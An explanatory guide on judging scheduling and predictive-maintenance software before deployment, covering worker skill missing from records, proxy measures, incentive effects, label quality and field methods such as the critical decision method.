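# Scheduling and maintenance AI and the worker skill its data leaves out: how to judge a system before deployment

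## Skill that records leave out, and the systems that rely on records

Employers use software to decide who works which shift, who takes the next job and when a machine needs servicing. The software relies on records of how long past jobs took, what a sensor measured, and which repair tickets someone closed and when. Much of what makes a worker good at a job does not appear in these records. Anyone approving one of these systems, or judging one already in use, needs to know what is missing and whether it will change the software's decisions.

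*When to Care* (Röhl, 2023) describes a morning in 2017 with the Swiss railway crew that looks after signals and track switches around Zurich. At about 7:50, a diagnostic system reported a problem with a switch in the suburb of Thalwil, and the crew received a ticket with the lowest of four priorities. They had just reached the motorway when a top-priority ticket called them back to Zurich central station. By the time they got to Thalwil, the alarm had cleared, but they cleaned and oiled the switch to be safe. Later they told Harry, a veteran colleague, who knew that someone had serviced the switch a few days earlier and suspected that this had caused the trouble with the diagnostics.

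The crew did not know the switch had recently been serviced until Harry told them. The diagnostic system did not take the service into account either. As Röhl describes it, the system measures the control current in the switch and reports an error when the current exceeds a reference value. A database could easily record recent services. But the technicians had only a correlation, as Röhl points out, to support the theory that fresh servicing upset the diagnostics. Before anyone builds that theory into software, or overrules software because of it, someone should compare alarms from recently serviced switches with alarms from the rest.

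For the purpose of approving a system, unrecorded skill is ability or knowledge that affects the results of work but does not appear in the data the system uses. Some of it is private information, meaning relevant facts that a worker or manager knows and the system lacks, such as the recent service at Thalwil. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words and sometimes could not. Harry's colleagues value him for something closer to tacit knowledge. He remembers similar faults at other places, suspects a common cause, and often stays after his shift to take measurements and find it.

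### How the software directs a working day

A scheduling or task-assignment optimizer starts from a list of jobs, a list of workers and a set of rules that no schedule may break, such as qualifications, deadlines and rest periods. It searches the permitted schedules for the one that scores best on an objective function, the quantity that its builders want as large or as small as possible. In the simplest version the software minimizes

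total time = sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the average time that worker i has taken on jobs of type j, and x(i, j) is 1 if worker i gets job j and 0 if not. Real schedulers add terms for travel, overtime and lateness. What the worker sees is a roster, or the next job on a phone.

An invented example shows how a scheduling system can overlook unrecorded skill. Anna takes 40 minutes on average to free a stuck switch and 60 to repair a signal. Ben takes 50 and 90. With one job of each type to assign, the optimizer gives Anna the signal and Ben the switch, for a total of 110 minutes instead of 130. But suppose Ben is slow on signals because he looks for the underlying cause, and that this saves an hour of return visits on average. Subtracting that hour brings his signal repair down to 30 minutes and the rejected schedule to 70, making it the better one.

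The arithmetic was right both times. The problem was using job time as a proxy for skill, that is, as a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Ben may simply be slow, but job times alone cannot settle that. An employer could trace return visits through its work orders, which record the fault, action taken, parts and time for each maintenance job. Or it could run a pilot, a limited trial with a comparison group, before full deployment.

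Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when a model of sensor and historical data forecasts a fault, rather than after a breakdown or on a fixed schedule. The Zurich system did this with a simple threshold on the current. Developers of such systems want to add weather data and machine learning to estimate a switch's remaining useful life, the number of days before it stops working.

Workers receive the forecast as an order. An alarm becomes a ticket, the software sets its priority by the switch's location, and a crew drives out. Röhl found that technicians went onto the tracks earlier and more often as a result, because the system raised alarms for switches that were a little stiff but still moved, which the crew would have left alone for the time being. The technicians kept some discretion. Oiling the Thalwil switch after the alarm had cleared was a small override, which is a decision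 by a worker or manager to depart from what the system recommends or orders.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate work. The review article *Algorithmic Management* traces the concept to a 2015 study of ride-hailing companies such as Uber, where the software largely runs without a human manager. In most other workplaces, according to the review, the software prompts a manager, who must then act. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) notes that tools bought for purposes other than managing people may also work as algorithmic management in practice. A diagnostic system for switches does so once its alarms determine where a crew works.

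### How many workplaces use such systems

Published figures on how many firms use these tools vary widely. The highest come from asking firms whether they have any tool of this sort. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on an employer survey, published in 2025, that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one of these uses, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. For tools that instruct workers, including those that allocate schedules and activities, the share was still around 90% in the United States but fell to an average of 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan.

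These counts are generous because a firm needs only one tool to qualify as an adopter, and the definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. The OECD itself attributes its high totals to this broad definition.

Surveys of workers give lower numbers. For its AIM-WORK survey, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that software allocates working time for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%. Automated direction of work is most common in transport, and health and manufacturing also rank high. Workers in the skilled trades, which include most mechanics and repairers, reported an average of 0.86 out of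 eight forms of algorithmic management, compared with 1.19 for machine operators. The country profiles that Suarez-Vergne, Hemmert and colleagues (2026) published in July draw on the same survey, which remains the Centre's newest data.

Estimates from other European surveys differ. EPRS lists one that puts adoption at 14.5% of firms, and two that put the share of affected workers at 42.3% and 51.3%. The results depend heavily on the question asked, as Denmark's figures show. In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, Denmark has the highest share of affected workers in the EU, at 70%. In AIM-WORK, 24% of Danish workers have their hours allocated by software, the same as the EU average.

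The AIM-WORK figures are the right ones for scheduling and task assignment in Europe because they count the people whose day the software arranges. There is no equivalent for predictive maintenance, which is not among the OECD's 15 uses or the eight in AIM-WORK.

### Four reasons why a skill goes unrecorded

Skill can be missing from the data because the form has no field for it, nobody asked about it, the worker withholds it, or the worker cannot put it into words. Finding out which cause applies is worthwhile, since a remedy that works for one will often fail for another.

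*Invisible Data Curation Practices* (Sporsem, Hatling and Mikalsen, 2021) examines the work of janitors at three organizations in the Norwegian town of Molde. Each organization had recently installed software meant to hold all the information about its buildings. The researchers shadowed four janitors for four hours each and interviewed three managers. That sample is too small to show how common the findings are, but the paper explains very well why information stays out of a system.

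One janitor kept using an old paper procedure for a firefighting system because it had a comment field, where he noted unusual occurrences, and the digital checklist did not. Adding the field would be an easy fix, but someone would also have to decide who reads the comments. An optimizer that takes job times as its input can't use a comment until somebody turns it into a number or a category.

Records can also go out of date when the system has a field for the information. Another janitor kept his own spreadsheet of ventilation filters because the official system, which held the same information, made him open each unit separately to put together the annual order. He needed a list he could send to the supplier, so he kept the spreadsheet current and stopped updating the official record.

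The janitors rarely recorded small unplanned jobs, such as changing a fluorescent tube or tightening a leaking tap, and saw no use for the information. When the researchers asked, the managers described it as "incredibly useful data", but nobody had explained this to the janitors. The employers tried to make reporting easier by letting janitors upload a photograph from a phone with no further entry, but it made no difference. One janitor said he forgot because it "has no importance". Sporsem and colleagues had the impression that janitors recorded more, and did it better, once they knew what the data was for. With so few people, that is only an impression, but asking and explaining take little effort to try.

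It is harder to deal with workers who deliberately withhold information about their work. The janitors used to fit inspections around other jobs, for example by checking a water-heater room after fixing a toilet in the same building. Then one janitor had to scan tags that timestamped each inspection, and he ended up driving back to buildings to sign off inspections he had already done. His colleagues hid their own inspection work from managers because they feared similar changes.

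Some workers hide what they do because they fear how their employer will use the information. Adding a field to the records or running a training course won't persuade them to disclose it, and stricter scanning would confirm their fear. They need a credible assurance about what the employer will do with the information. Hidden work isn't necessarily skilled work, though, because people also conceal slack time and mistakes.

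The remaining kind is knowledge that the worker cannot put into words. The janitors noticed faults by smell, touch and sight. An odd smell in a technical room could mean overheating equipment, and a discoloured patch could mean condensation. A janitor can easily write "smells of overheating, check the pump", but may find it much harder to describe the smell well enough for a newcomer to tell it from the room's ordinary smell. The employer can record the janitor's conclusion without the knowledge behind it, install a sensor that detects the same condition, or keep an experienced person in the building and have the newcomer train alongside them. Demanding a fuller written description is likely to produce a worthless document.

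### What people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic statement of this last difficulty in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His examples were riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it.

Polanyi's explanation is that a person doing something skilled relies on many particulars while attending to something else, and the particulars get their meaning from that other thing. A fitter tightening a bolt attends to the joint and relies on sensations in his wrist. Polanyi held that focusing wholly on a particular destroys its meaning, so if the fitter switches his attention to his wrist, he can no longer use the sensations to judge the joint. If that is right, an interviewer would do better to watch the fitter tighten good and bad joints than to ask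 him to list the sensations.

In his 1945 paper *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that some intelligence must lie in the action itself, not only in considering a truth or rule before applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent action required first considering a truth or rule, then considering a rule intelligently would require considering another rule about how to do so, and so on without end.

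Two electricians may know the same fault-finding manual by heart, but one may still find faults faster because she sees which page applies. A scheduling system that stores only certificates and completed courses treats them as equals. Philosophers still dispute Ryle's conclusion. Critics called intellectualists hold that grasping propositions does make the difference between intelligent and unintelligent action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle against one version of that reply. An approver doesn't need to settle the dispute, because neither side thinks that being able to recite the manual is enough to make someone a good electrician.

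How much of this could a database ever hold? The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book of 2010, gives the most useful answer, because he breaks tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realize what another person needs to hear. Harry's news about the Thalwil switch belongs here, and so do the janitors' hidden inspections.
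- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balancing on a bicycle or feeling that a bolt is about to shear.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life, and a person acquires it by taking part. A technician's sense of which faults the railway will tolerate until next week is an example.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge could not, "as far as we can foresee". In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

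The Zurich switches show much the same division. A current sensor picks up the stiffness that a technician might feel by hand. But the engineers' threshold differed from the technicians' practice on how stiff a switch may get before someone should go out to it, and a better sensor would not have resolved that difference.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence for collective tacit knowledge shows only that people learn from one another, which does not require knowledge that belongs to the group as such. If Turner is right, the case for a barrier in principle is weaker than Collins thought. Collins also wrote before large language models, which pick up many social conventions from text without anyone stating the rules. But they need text to learn from, and a maintenance crew may never have written anything that reflects its shared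 sense of what can wait.

Collins warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person trying to learn them. A claim that a skill "can't be put into words" is therefore weak evidence that it can't, since perhaps nobody has asked about it properly.

Other knowledge is easy to put into words but still doesn't reach the system in time. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) calls it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of a machine that stands partly idle or of "somebody's skill which could be better utilized". One of the Molde janitors learned in conversation that a tenant was moving and guessed correctly that the pavement outside would fill with clutter, which was local knowledge that would be useless by the following week.

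Hayek argued that statistics cannot capture such knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to group together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Those details may decide the case at hand, so he concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision. He was writing about planning whole economies, and his argument is weaker inside a single firm, where a janitor with a phone can report a blocked pavement in seconds if someone is there to act on the message.

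Hayek also saw that the "man on the spot" knows too little about what is happening elsewhere. He thought that in an economy, prices supply the missing information. A maintenance crew has no such prices and relies on a dispatcher or a ticket system. Nobody in the van to Thalwil that morning could have known that something more urgent had failed at the station they had just left.

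## Working out what the system measures and rewards

The ticket system that directs such a crew ranks the work by quantities that somebody chose. Algorithms have no purposes of their own, as Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context*, so an organization has to define the objective for them. A review should start by finding out what the organization chose. The reviewer should ask the vendor, or the employer's own developers, for the following in writing:

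- The objective function, with every weight or ranking, as configured for this workplace.
- The inputs, with a definition of each field, who or what fills it in, and when.
- The constraints, meaning the rules no schedule may break, and who can change them.
- The labels, if any part of the system learned from examples. These are the answers that developers treated as correct in training and testing. Ask who produced them and what information those people had.
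- The updating rule: how often the system recalculates its figures for workers or machines, and from which jobs.
- Every use of those figures outside the scheduler, such as in pay, appraisals or the allocation of overtime.

The next step is to mark each quantity as a direct measure or a proxy. The same database column may need both marks, because the right mark depends on how the data is used. Job time is a direct measure if the question is when the van will be free again, but a proxy if the question is who is good at the job.

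### What commercial schedulers count

Buyers can learn some of what a system measures and rewards from the vendor's manuals before signing a contract. Salesforce describes a scheduler that grades each available time slot and technician on each objective, multiplies each grade by a weight, and adds a value for the job's priority. In its worked example, a solar company gives a weight of 4 to early service, 4 to sending a preferred technician and 2 to short travel. Someone at the company has to choose these weights, and different weights could send different technicians to the same jobs.

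Microsoft's *Define optimization goals* describes an optimizer that considers objectives in ranked order. Microsoft warns customers not to rank minimum travel time first, because the software might then schedule nothing to keep travel time at zero. In its sample ranking, matching the technician's skill to the job comes third, after working hours and travel. A default goal called "Maximize Productivity" applies until someone picks another, so a reviewer needs to see the settings in use.

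ServiceNow's *Objectives and constraints used with Schedule Optimization* (2025) offers the longest list, with more than two dozen objectives that cover, among other things, overtime, travel, lateness and mismatches between a technician's skill level and the job's. None of them rewards a repair that lasts. An employer could partly make up for this by using another option on the list, naming preferred technicians for certain jobs, provided that a dispatcher knows whom to name.

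Some products also adjust the expected job time to the technician. ServiceNow's *Configuring Field Service Agent Efficiency* (2026) describes dividing the planned duration by an efficiency score between 0 and 2. In its example, a technician with a score of 1.2 is expected to repair a laptop in 50 minutes instead of 60, and counts as the best suited for that reason alone. PTC's *Impact of Technician Efficiency Factor on Service Duration* describes a similar score, where 2.0 halves the expected time and 0.5 doubles it. In both products, staff enter the score. Oracle's *Calculate Activity Duration* describes software that learns durations from completed jobs and keeps a profile for each worker. A reviewer should find out where the number comes from, because a supervisor's guess and a three-year average are prone to different errors.

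### The assignment problem with a term missing

Adding the constraints to the earlier formula for total time gives the full assignment problem:

minimize the sum, over all workers i and jobs j, of c(i, j) × x(i, j)

subject to:

- for each job j, the sum of x(i, j) over all workers = 1
- for each worker i, the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all jobs ≤ H(i)
- x(i, j) = 0 or 1

As before, c is the time a worker takes on a job, and x shows which worker gets the job. The constraints require each job to go to exactly one worker and each worker's total time to stay within the available hours, H(i).

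Now suppose that the employer's real cost is c(i, j) + s(i, j), where s(i, j) stands for everything about that worker on that job that the data leaves out. Return visits would make it larger, and trouble prevented elsewhere would make it smaller. For a single job, the software picks Ben over Ana if his recorded time is lower. That choice is wrong only if

s(Ben) − s(Ana) > c(Ana) − c(Ben)

so the unrecorded difference has to exceed the recorded one.

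A scheduler can leave out many factors and still pick the best schedule. If a job is equally awkward for everyone, leaving that out changes every schedule's score by the same amount, so the best schedule stays the same. The same is true if a worker is better than the records suggest by an equal margin on every job, as long as each worker gets a fixed number of jobs and the limits on hours don't affect the assignments. A missing skill changes who should do which job when it helps more on some jobs than on others. Anyone who claims that a scheduler overlooks a skill should therefore be able to say which jobs the skill helps with, and roughly how much.

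### How Ben comes to look faster than Ana

In a second invented example, easy jobs take either technician 1 hour, while hard jobs take Ana 3 hours and Ben 5. The dispatcher knows this, so she gives Ana 20 easy and 20 hard jobs, and Ben 36 easy and 4 hard. The records have no field for difficulty and show only an average time per job, which is 2.0 hours for Ana and 1.4 for Ben. Ben therefore appears faster, although he takes as long as Ana on easy jobs and longer on hard ones.

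| Who gets what | Ana's jobs | Ana's hours (average) | Ben's jobs | Ben's hours (average) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's split | 20 easy, 20 hard | 80 (2.0) | 36 easy, 4 hard | 56 (1.4) | 136 |
| Even split | 28 easy, 12 hard | 64 (1.6) | 28 easy, 12 hard | 88 (2.2) | 152 |
| All hard jobs to Ana | 16 easy, 24 hard | 88 (2.2) | 40 easy | 40 (1.0) | 128 |

Suppose a scheduling system takes over and must give Ana and Ben 40 jobs each. Without a difficulty field, it has only one hours-per-job figure for each worker, so it forecasts 40 × 2.0 + 40 × 1.4 = 136 hours for every possible split and has no reason to prefer one. If each worker happens to get half the easy jobs and half the hard ones, the real total is 152 hours, about 12% more than under the dispatcher. If Ben happens to get all 24 hard jobs, the total reaches 176.

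The dispatcher's schedule wasn't the most efficient either. Giving Ana every hard job would have brought the total down to 128. Perhaps Ben needs a few hard jobs to learn on, or perhaps the dispatcher never calculated that total. A reviewer should ask, because the dispatcher's judgment also needs checking. The most efficient schedule in the table also makes Ana look worst, with an average time more than twice Ben's.

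An even split wastes 16 hours, but it gives both technicians the same mix of jobs. Ana's new average is 1.6 hours and Ben's is 2.2, which reverses the ranking and exposes the error. Someone has to look at the new jobs separately, though, because combining them with the old ones gives each technician 144 hours over 80 jobs, an average of 1.8, which makes them look equally good.

Sending more work to the man who looks faster can preserve the error. Suppose the software moves ten of Ana's jobs to Ben, and the dispatcher, who still has a veto, lets only easy ones go. Ana is left with 10 easy and 20 hard jobs, and her average rises to 2.33 hours. Ben's falls to 1.32. Total hours are still 136, so nothing seems to have gone wrong, but the gap between the averages has grown from 0.6 hours to about 1.0. If the employer then removes the veto and the software sends everything to Ben, his average will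 climb towards 2.2 hours. That is still below Ana's, which stays at 2.33 because she has no new jobs to change it. The software therefore keeps sending all the work to Ben, even though 80 jobs now take 176 hours instead of 136.

Few employers would let it go that far, and limits on Ben's hours would stop it first. But ServiceNow offers one objective that balances the number of tasks between technicians and another that rewards quick technicians, so an employer's choice of weights can help expose such an error or help preserve it. Oracle's *Statistics* describes a routing module that assigns jobs using figures calculated separately for each worker. The error could survive in that kind of loop, depending on how well the job types separate easy work from hard.

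Workers can also skew the mix without a dispatcher. *What's in a Queue?* (2026), an online experiment, studied "cherry-picking", defined as taking an easier job than the one that has waited longest. It distinguishes whether job order correlates with performance from whether it causes it, and counts errors as well as completion time. A reviewer of job-time records should do the same and ask whether workers choose their own jobs.

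### What happens to the work nobody measures

Ana and Ben don't change how they work during the example, but people who know that the software counts job time may change how they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic theory of how they respond. One of its examples is a factory worker who has to produce output and look after the machine. If the employer pays by the piece, the worker may produce more pieces but neglect the machine.

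In one model of bonus pay, a worker divides time between two activities, only one of which the employer can measure. Both are equally tiring, and the worker is content to put in a certain amount of time without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how that time is divided and will follow instructions. Once the employer adds a bonus for the measured activity, only time spent on that activity earns extra money, so the worker spends all of it there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the best bonus is therefore zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

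When neither activity drops to zero, the best rate of bonus rises and falls with

B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

Here B1 and B2 are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured activity is worth to the employer. C12 is how much harder extra effort on one activity makes the other, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured activity becomes tiring on its own. If the two compete for the same hours, C12 is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If doing one makes the other easier, as when a technician finds faults sooner because she keeps careful notes, C12 is negative and a bonus for the measured activity helps both. So the objection that a system leaves some work unmeasured has force when that work competes with the measured work for the same time.

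A scheduler can create such a reward without paying any bonus, because short job times are worth money if they bring overtime or better shifts. Harry, the Zurich veteran, would score worse if he took his extra measurements during timed work. The list of documents therefore includes every use of the figures outside the scheduler.

The unmeasured work would collapse completely only if the worker didn't care which activity he did. Harry evidently does care, since he stays after his shift to do it. In trades where people take pride in the result, it is more reasonable to expect a slower drift towards the measured work. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is also indirect. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory but doesn't test how workers behave under scheduling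 software.

Another remedy in the model, besides weaker rewards, is to put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. An employer could time routine replacements and leave fault-finding untimed. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that this sometimes can't be done, because a worker can trade care for speed within a single task.

### Labels that stand in for the truth

In systems that learn from examples, the labels can also be proxies. Developers test these systems against the labels, so a high score means only that the output agrees with them.

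*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images over 11 months in 2019. The managers, who were radiologists or other medically trained specialists, began with a standard accuracy score called the AUC, on which 1 is perfect. A tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had a reported score of 0.989. When the hospital piloted the tools on its own cases, none of the five met expectations. One manager called a brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp.

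To find the reason, the managers looked at how the developers had produced the labels, known as "ground truth". They found that the radiologists whom one mammogram tool had reportedly beaten had judged each image without the patient's earlier ones. The developers had wanted a fair comparison, since the software also had only the current image. But radiologists routinely compare images over time and regard failing to do so as malpractice. The paper is not quite consistent about this tool's labels, which are biopsy results in one table but are produced by radiologists in the text. Either way, the radiologists the software beat were not working as they normally would.

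Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools captured experts' recorded answers ("know-what") but missed the practices by which experts reach them ("know-how"). That is plausible for the mammogram tool but harder to establish for all five, because the hospital's pilots mostly relied on labels from one or two of its own radiologists. A poor result could mean that the tool was wrong, that the hospital used a different standard, or that its radiologist had made a mistake. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Three of the five tools still went forward. The managers thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that a flawed tool might improve on it. They could also accept mistakes from a chest X-ray tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still make the diagnosis.

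AI for reading medical images has improved a great deal since 2019, so these pilots don't show how a current tool would perform, but the question about labels still applies. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a later position paper, traces the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s. One definition in that field was information from direct measurement on the ground, as opposed to interpretation of data collected from a distance. An expert's opinion of an image is an interpretation, so a reviewer should mark it as a proxy even when developers call it truth.

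Maintenance records raise the same problem. The crew oiled the Thalwil switch after the alarm had cleared. If a developer trains a model on that ticket, someone has to decide whether the alarm counts as a correctly detected fault, because the crew did some work, or as a false alarm. The model's reported accuracy will depend on that decision.

In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise managers to ask the vendor how it made the labels, then check the answer by searching the technical reports for "label" and "ground truth". They also advise managers to ask their own experts how the profession judges a good decision, and to compare that standard with the vendor's labels. They treat a vendor's reluctance to discuss this as a serious warning sign.

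### Would more data fields solve the problem?

A developer could fairly reply that better data would solve this problem, and for Ana and Ben it would. With one extra field marking each job as easy or hard, the software would have four averages instead of two and would find the 128-hour schedule that the dispatcher missed. Such fields exist. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025) describes a scheduler that divides customers' requests into easy and hard and decides which kind an employee gets each working hour. ServiceNow lets employers set a separate efficiency score for each type of task.

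The difficulty field helps with scheduling only if someone can fill it in before the software assigns the job. A fault that sounds easy over the phone may turn out to be hard, and a label added afterwards will correct the averages but not that day's schedule. Whoever fills in the field also needs to have no stake in the answer, because if hard jobs earn extra credit, people who benefit will soon label more jobs as hard.

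The system also needs enough jobs to learn from. Ben's 5-hour average on hard jobs comes from only four jobs. If the times of hard jobs typically vary by about 2 hours either side of the average, the uncertainty in an average of four is about 1 hour, so Ben's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7 hours. At 3 hours, he would be as fast as Ana. Each field added to the data leaves fewer jobs to average. Dividing the 80 jobs among two technicians, two levels of difficulty and five types of fault leaves an average of four jobs for each combination.

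A new field is also useless until the objective function or the time estimates use it. An employer might record every return visit and still run an optimizer that has no term for them. *Learning State-Dependent Policy Parametrizations for Dynamic Technician Routing with Rework* (2024) notes that existing research on assigning technicians to tasks of varying difficulty assumed that every technician could complete any task with certainty, and that technicians differed only in how long they took. Its own model allows for failed repairs and repeat visits. According to the 2026 manual, ServiceNow's efficiency score still changes only the expected duration.

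Language models can process written comments, like the ones the Molde janitor wrote on his paper form, without a person first sorting them into categories. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, suggests using them to bring peer feedback into evaluations that now leave out mentoring and informal leadership, though the paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea. *StaffPro* (2025) describes an agent built on a language model that assigns tasks and updates its estimates of each worker's attributes from colleagues' feedback, performance reviews and responses to proposed tasks. The design sensibly allows for people rating a colleague's skill above or below its real level. But the estimate still depends on colleagues who saw the work and are willing to be candid about it, and the janitors who hid their inspections from managers would have had little reason to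 report them to the software.

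## Finding out what workers do that is not recorded

If workers have reasons not to record what they do in the software, someone has to visit and find out, preferably before the system goes live. Once the software assigns jobs, it changes who does which work, and people adapt to what it measures, so a later visitor can't see how they worked before.

Ergonomists distinguish prescribed work, the job as manuals and managers describe it, from actual work, what people do to get it done. To find out about actual work, a reviewer has to go out with the workers, collect accounts of hard cases, compare practice with the written procedure, and ask what would fail if everyone followed the rules exactly.

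### What Xerox counted and what its technicians did

The best-known study of this gap is Orr's *Talking about Machines* (2016), first published in 1996. In the 1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, took the company's three-week repair course and then followed the technicians who serviced its photocopiers.

*Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports that Xerox's official view was that technicians only needed to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service manual directed everything else. The dispatch office recorded the calls each technician took and closed, the time spent and the parts used. Xerox understood the job through these few measures and used them in performance appraisals.

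*Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* (Orr, 2000) describes the job as looking after a three-way relationship between technician, customer and machine. The company, Orr writes, saw only "directed rote repair of identical broken machines". But the machines did not behave identically. *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, by Stewart Brand, quotes Orr's book on one copier that Xerox designed for fewer than 40,000 copies a month and then placed with customers who needed six or seven times that. New faults kept appearing that the manual's writers had not foreseen.

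Technicians dealt with such faults by telling each other stories. In one that Brand reprints, Xerox had fitted a new circuit board that no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the copier crashed and showed a misleading error code. The manual's advice for that code was to replace several other components. A second code that led to the right part appeared only occasionally. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours finding this out, and anyone who heard the story could avoid most of that work.

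In Xerox's records, that repair would have been one closed call with a very long job time. The benefit would have appeared later, as shorter job times for other technicians. A scheduler that ranked technicians by their own job times would have lowered the ranking of the man who solved the problem and raised the rankings of the technicians who heard about it from him.

Stories also helped during a diagnosis. Orr found that technicians often solved hard cases by reinterpreting facts they already had, and that a second technician made this easier by bringing another view and other cases to compare.

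The technicians also had to work with the customers. Users caused about half the problems, by Brand's account, and the technicians had a saying: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." They taught office staff the names of the parts so that nobody would report trouble with the collator when they meant the document feeder at the other end. One technician began by looking through the wastepaper bin, because people throw away bad copies and the flaws show what is wrong. Another could not find out why copies had suddenly turned very faint, and finally changed the toner. That worked, but he understood why only when a user mentioned refilling the bottle with toner for a different machine.

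Technicians worried more that a colleague might damage their relations with a customer than that the colleague might damage the machine. A scheduler that always sends the nearest person does not account for those relations. An employer can check whether this matters by comparing repeat calls from customers who usually see the same technician with repeat calls from customers who don't.

Orr's evidence is detailed, but he sympathized with the technicians and gives no figures on how long their repairs lasted. Some Xerox managers read the same findings as proof that technicians wasted time chatting. In 1991, Xerox got a partial test of whether the talk was useful when 21 technicians in Denver received two-way radios so that they could talk while working alone. Orr and Crowfoot could not measure the effect, though the technicians called the radios a great success. Xerox later ran its own test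 and, Orr reports, found savings. But the radios also spared technicians from hunting for a telephone, which was what had attracted them most at the start, so the savings don't show how much the talk itself was worth.

### Going out with the crew

Most technicians find their own practice unremarkable, as Orr discovered when Xerox asked them to write tips for a shared database called Eureka. Someone who has serviced the same machine for ten years adds some steps to the manual's procedure and skips others, but struggles to tell which of these would interest a stranger. Watching a job and asking about it straight afterwards, while the worker can still point at things, therefore works better than opening with "What do you do that isn't in the manual?"

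For each job, the reviewer should note what the procedure required, what the worker did, what prompted the difference, and what later appeared in the work order. The reviewer will need to return to the records for the last item.

The choice of crews also matters, because a reviewer who visits only the one nearest head office could easily miss how much the work differs between crews. Before the Denver trial, Orr spent three weeks with four groups that he and his colleagues had picked for contrast. One looked after small copiers, another looked after a larger model, and two rural teams covered every machine in their territory, which could include 30 or 40 types.

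Once the reviewer has the manual, they can ask what would stop working first if everyone followed it to the letter. Trade unions have long known that this can disrupt a lot of work, which is why working to rule is an effective protest. The Xerox manual sometimes called for replacing every circuit board in the machine, which was very expensive, and, as a last resort, replacing the copier. Researchers at the company thought that technicians who obeyed would have driven its customers away. Nobody tested that opinion, but an employer could fairly easily estimate the cost of such an instruction from parts prices and past faults.

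Some rules guard against rare accidents. An electrician who skips locking off the power, for example, usually finishes the job faster and without an accident. So for each rule that people routinely bend, the reviewer should also ask both the crew and a safety officer what could go wrong if nobody followed it.

### Asking about hard cases with the critical decision method

A few days of watching will mostly turn up ordinary jobs. For the difficult ones, the reviewer can use the critical decision method, an interview about one real incident that called for experience. It adapts a technique from 1954 for studying critical incidents, adding questions about what the expert noticed and how, as Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, explain. An earlier report for the US Army, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein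 and MacGregor, 1988), gives the procedure in detail. Put in order for a reviewer, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the person. Rank and years of service are unreliable guides to skill, and the best people may be too busy or dislike talking. Asking colleagues whom they phone when they are stuck is a sensible check.
2. Choose the incident. It should be recent, usually from the past three months, and one in which someone with less experience might have failed. Mistakes make good material too.
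3. Let the person tell the whole story with as little interruption as possible. This makes the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator.
4. Go through it again and build a timeline, with a sketch map if that helps. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US health research agency, recommends including both physical events, such as alarms, and what the person perceived and thought at the time.
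5. Mark the decision points, where the person could reasonably have done something else, or where a less experienced colleague would have.
6. Probe each of those points. What did you see, hear or smell? What were you trying to achieve, and did that change? Did it remind you of an earlier case? What information did you want and not have? Where would a beginner have gone wrong?
7. Write up the account and take it back to the person for correction.

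Before approving software, the reviewer should also write beside each cue whether the system receives it, in which field, and whether it arrives before the decision.

The repeated passes are based on a theory about how experts decide. Klein and MacGregor argue that experienced fire commanders rarely compare a list of options. They recognize a situation as a familiar type, think of the usual response, and may imagine carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they change the plan or move on to the next one. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, rejected the usual harness, then a second piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt. If experts do work like this, it is safer to ask what they noticed than to ask "Why did you choose A over B?", which may lead them to make up a comparison that never took place.

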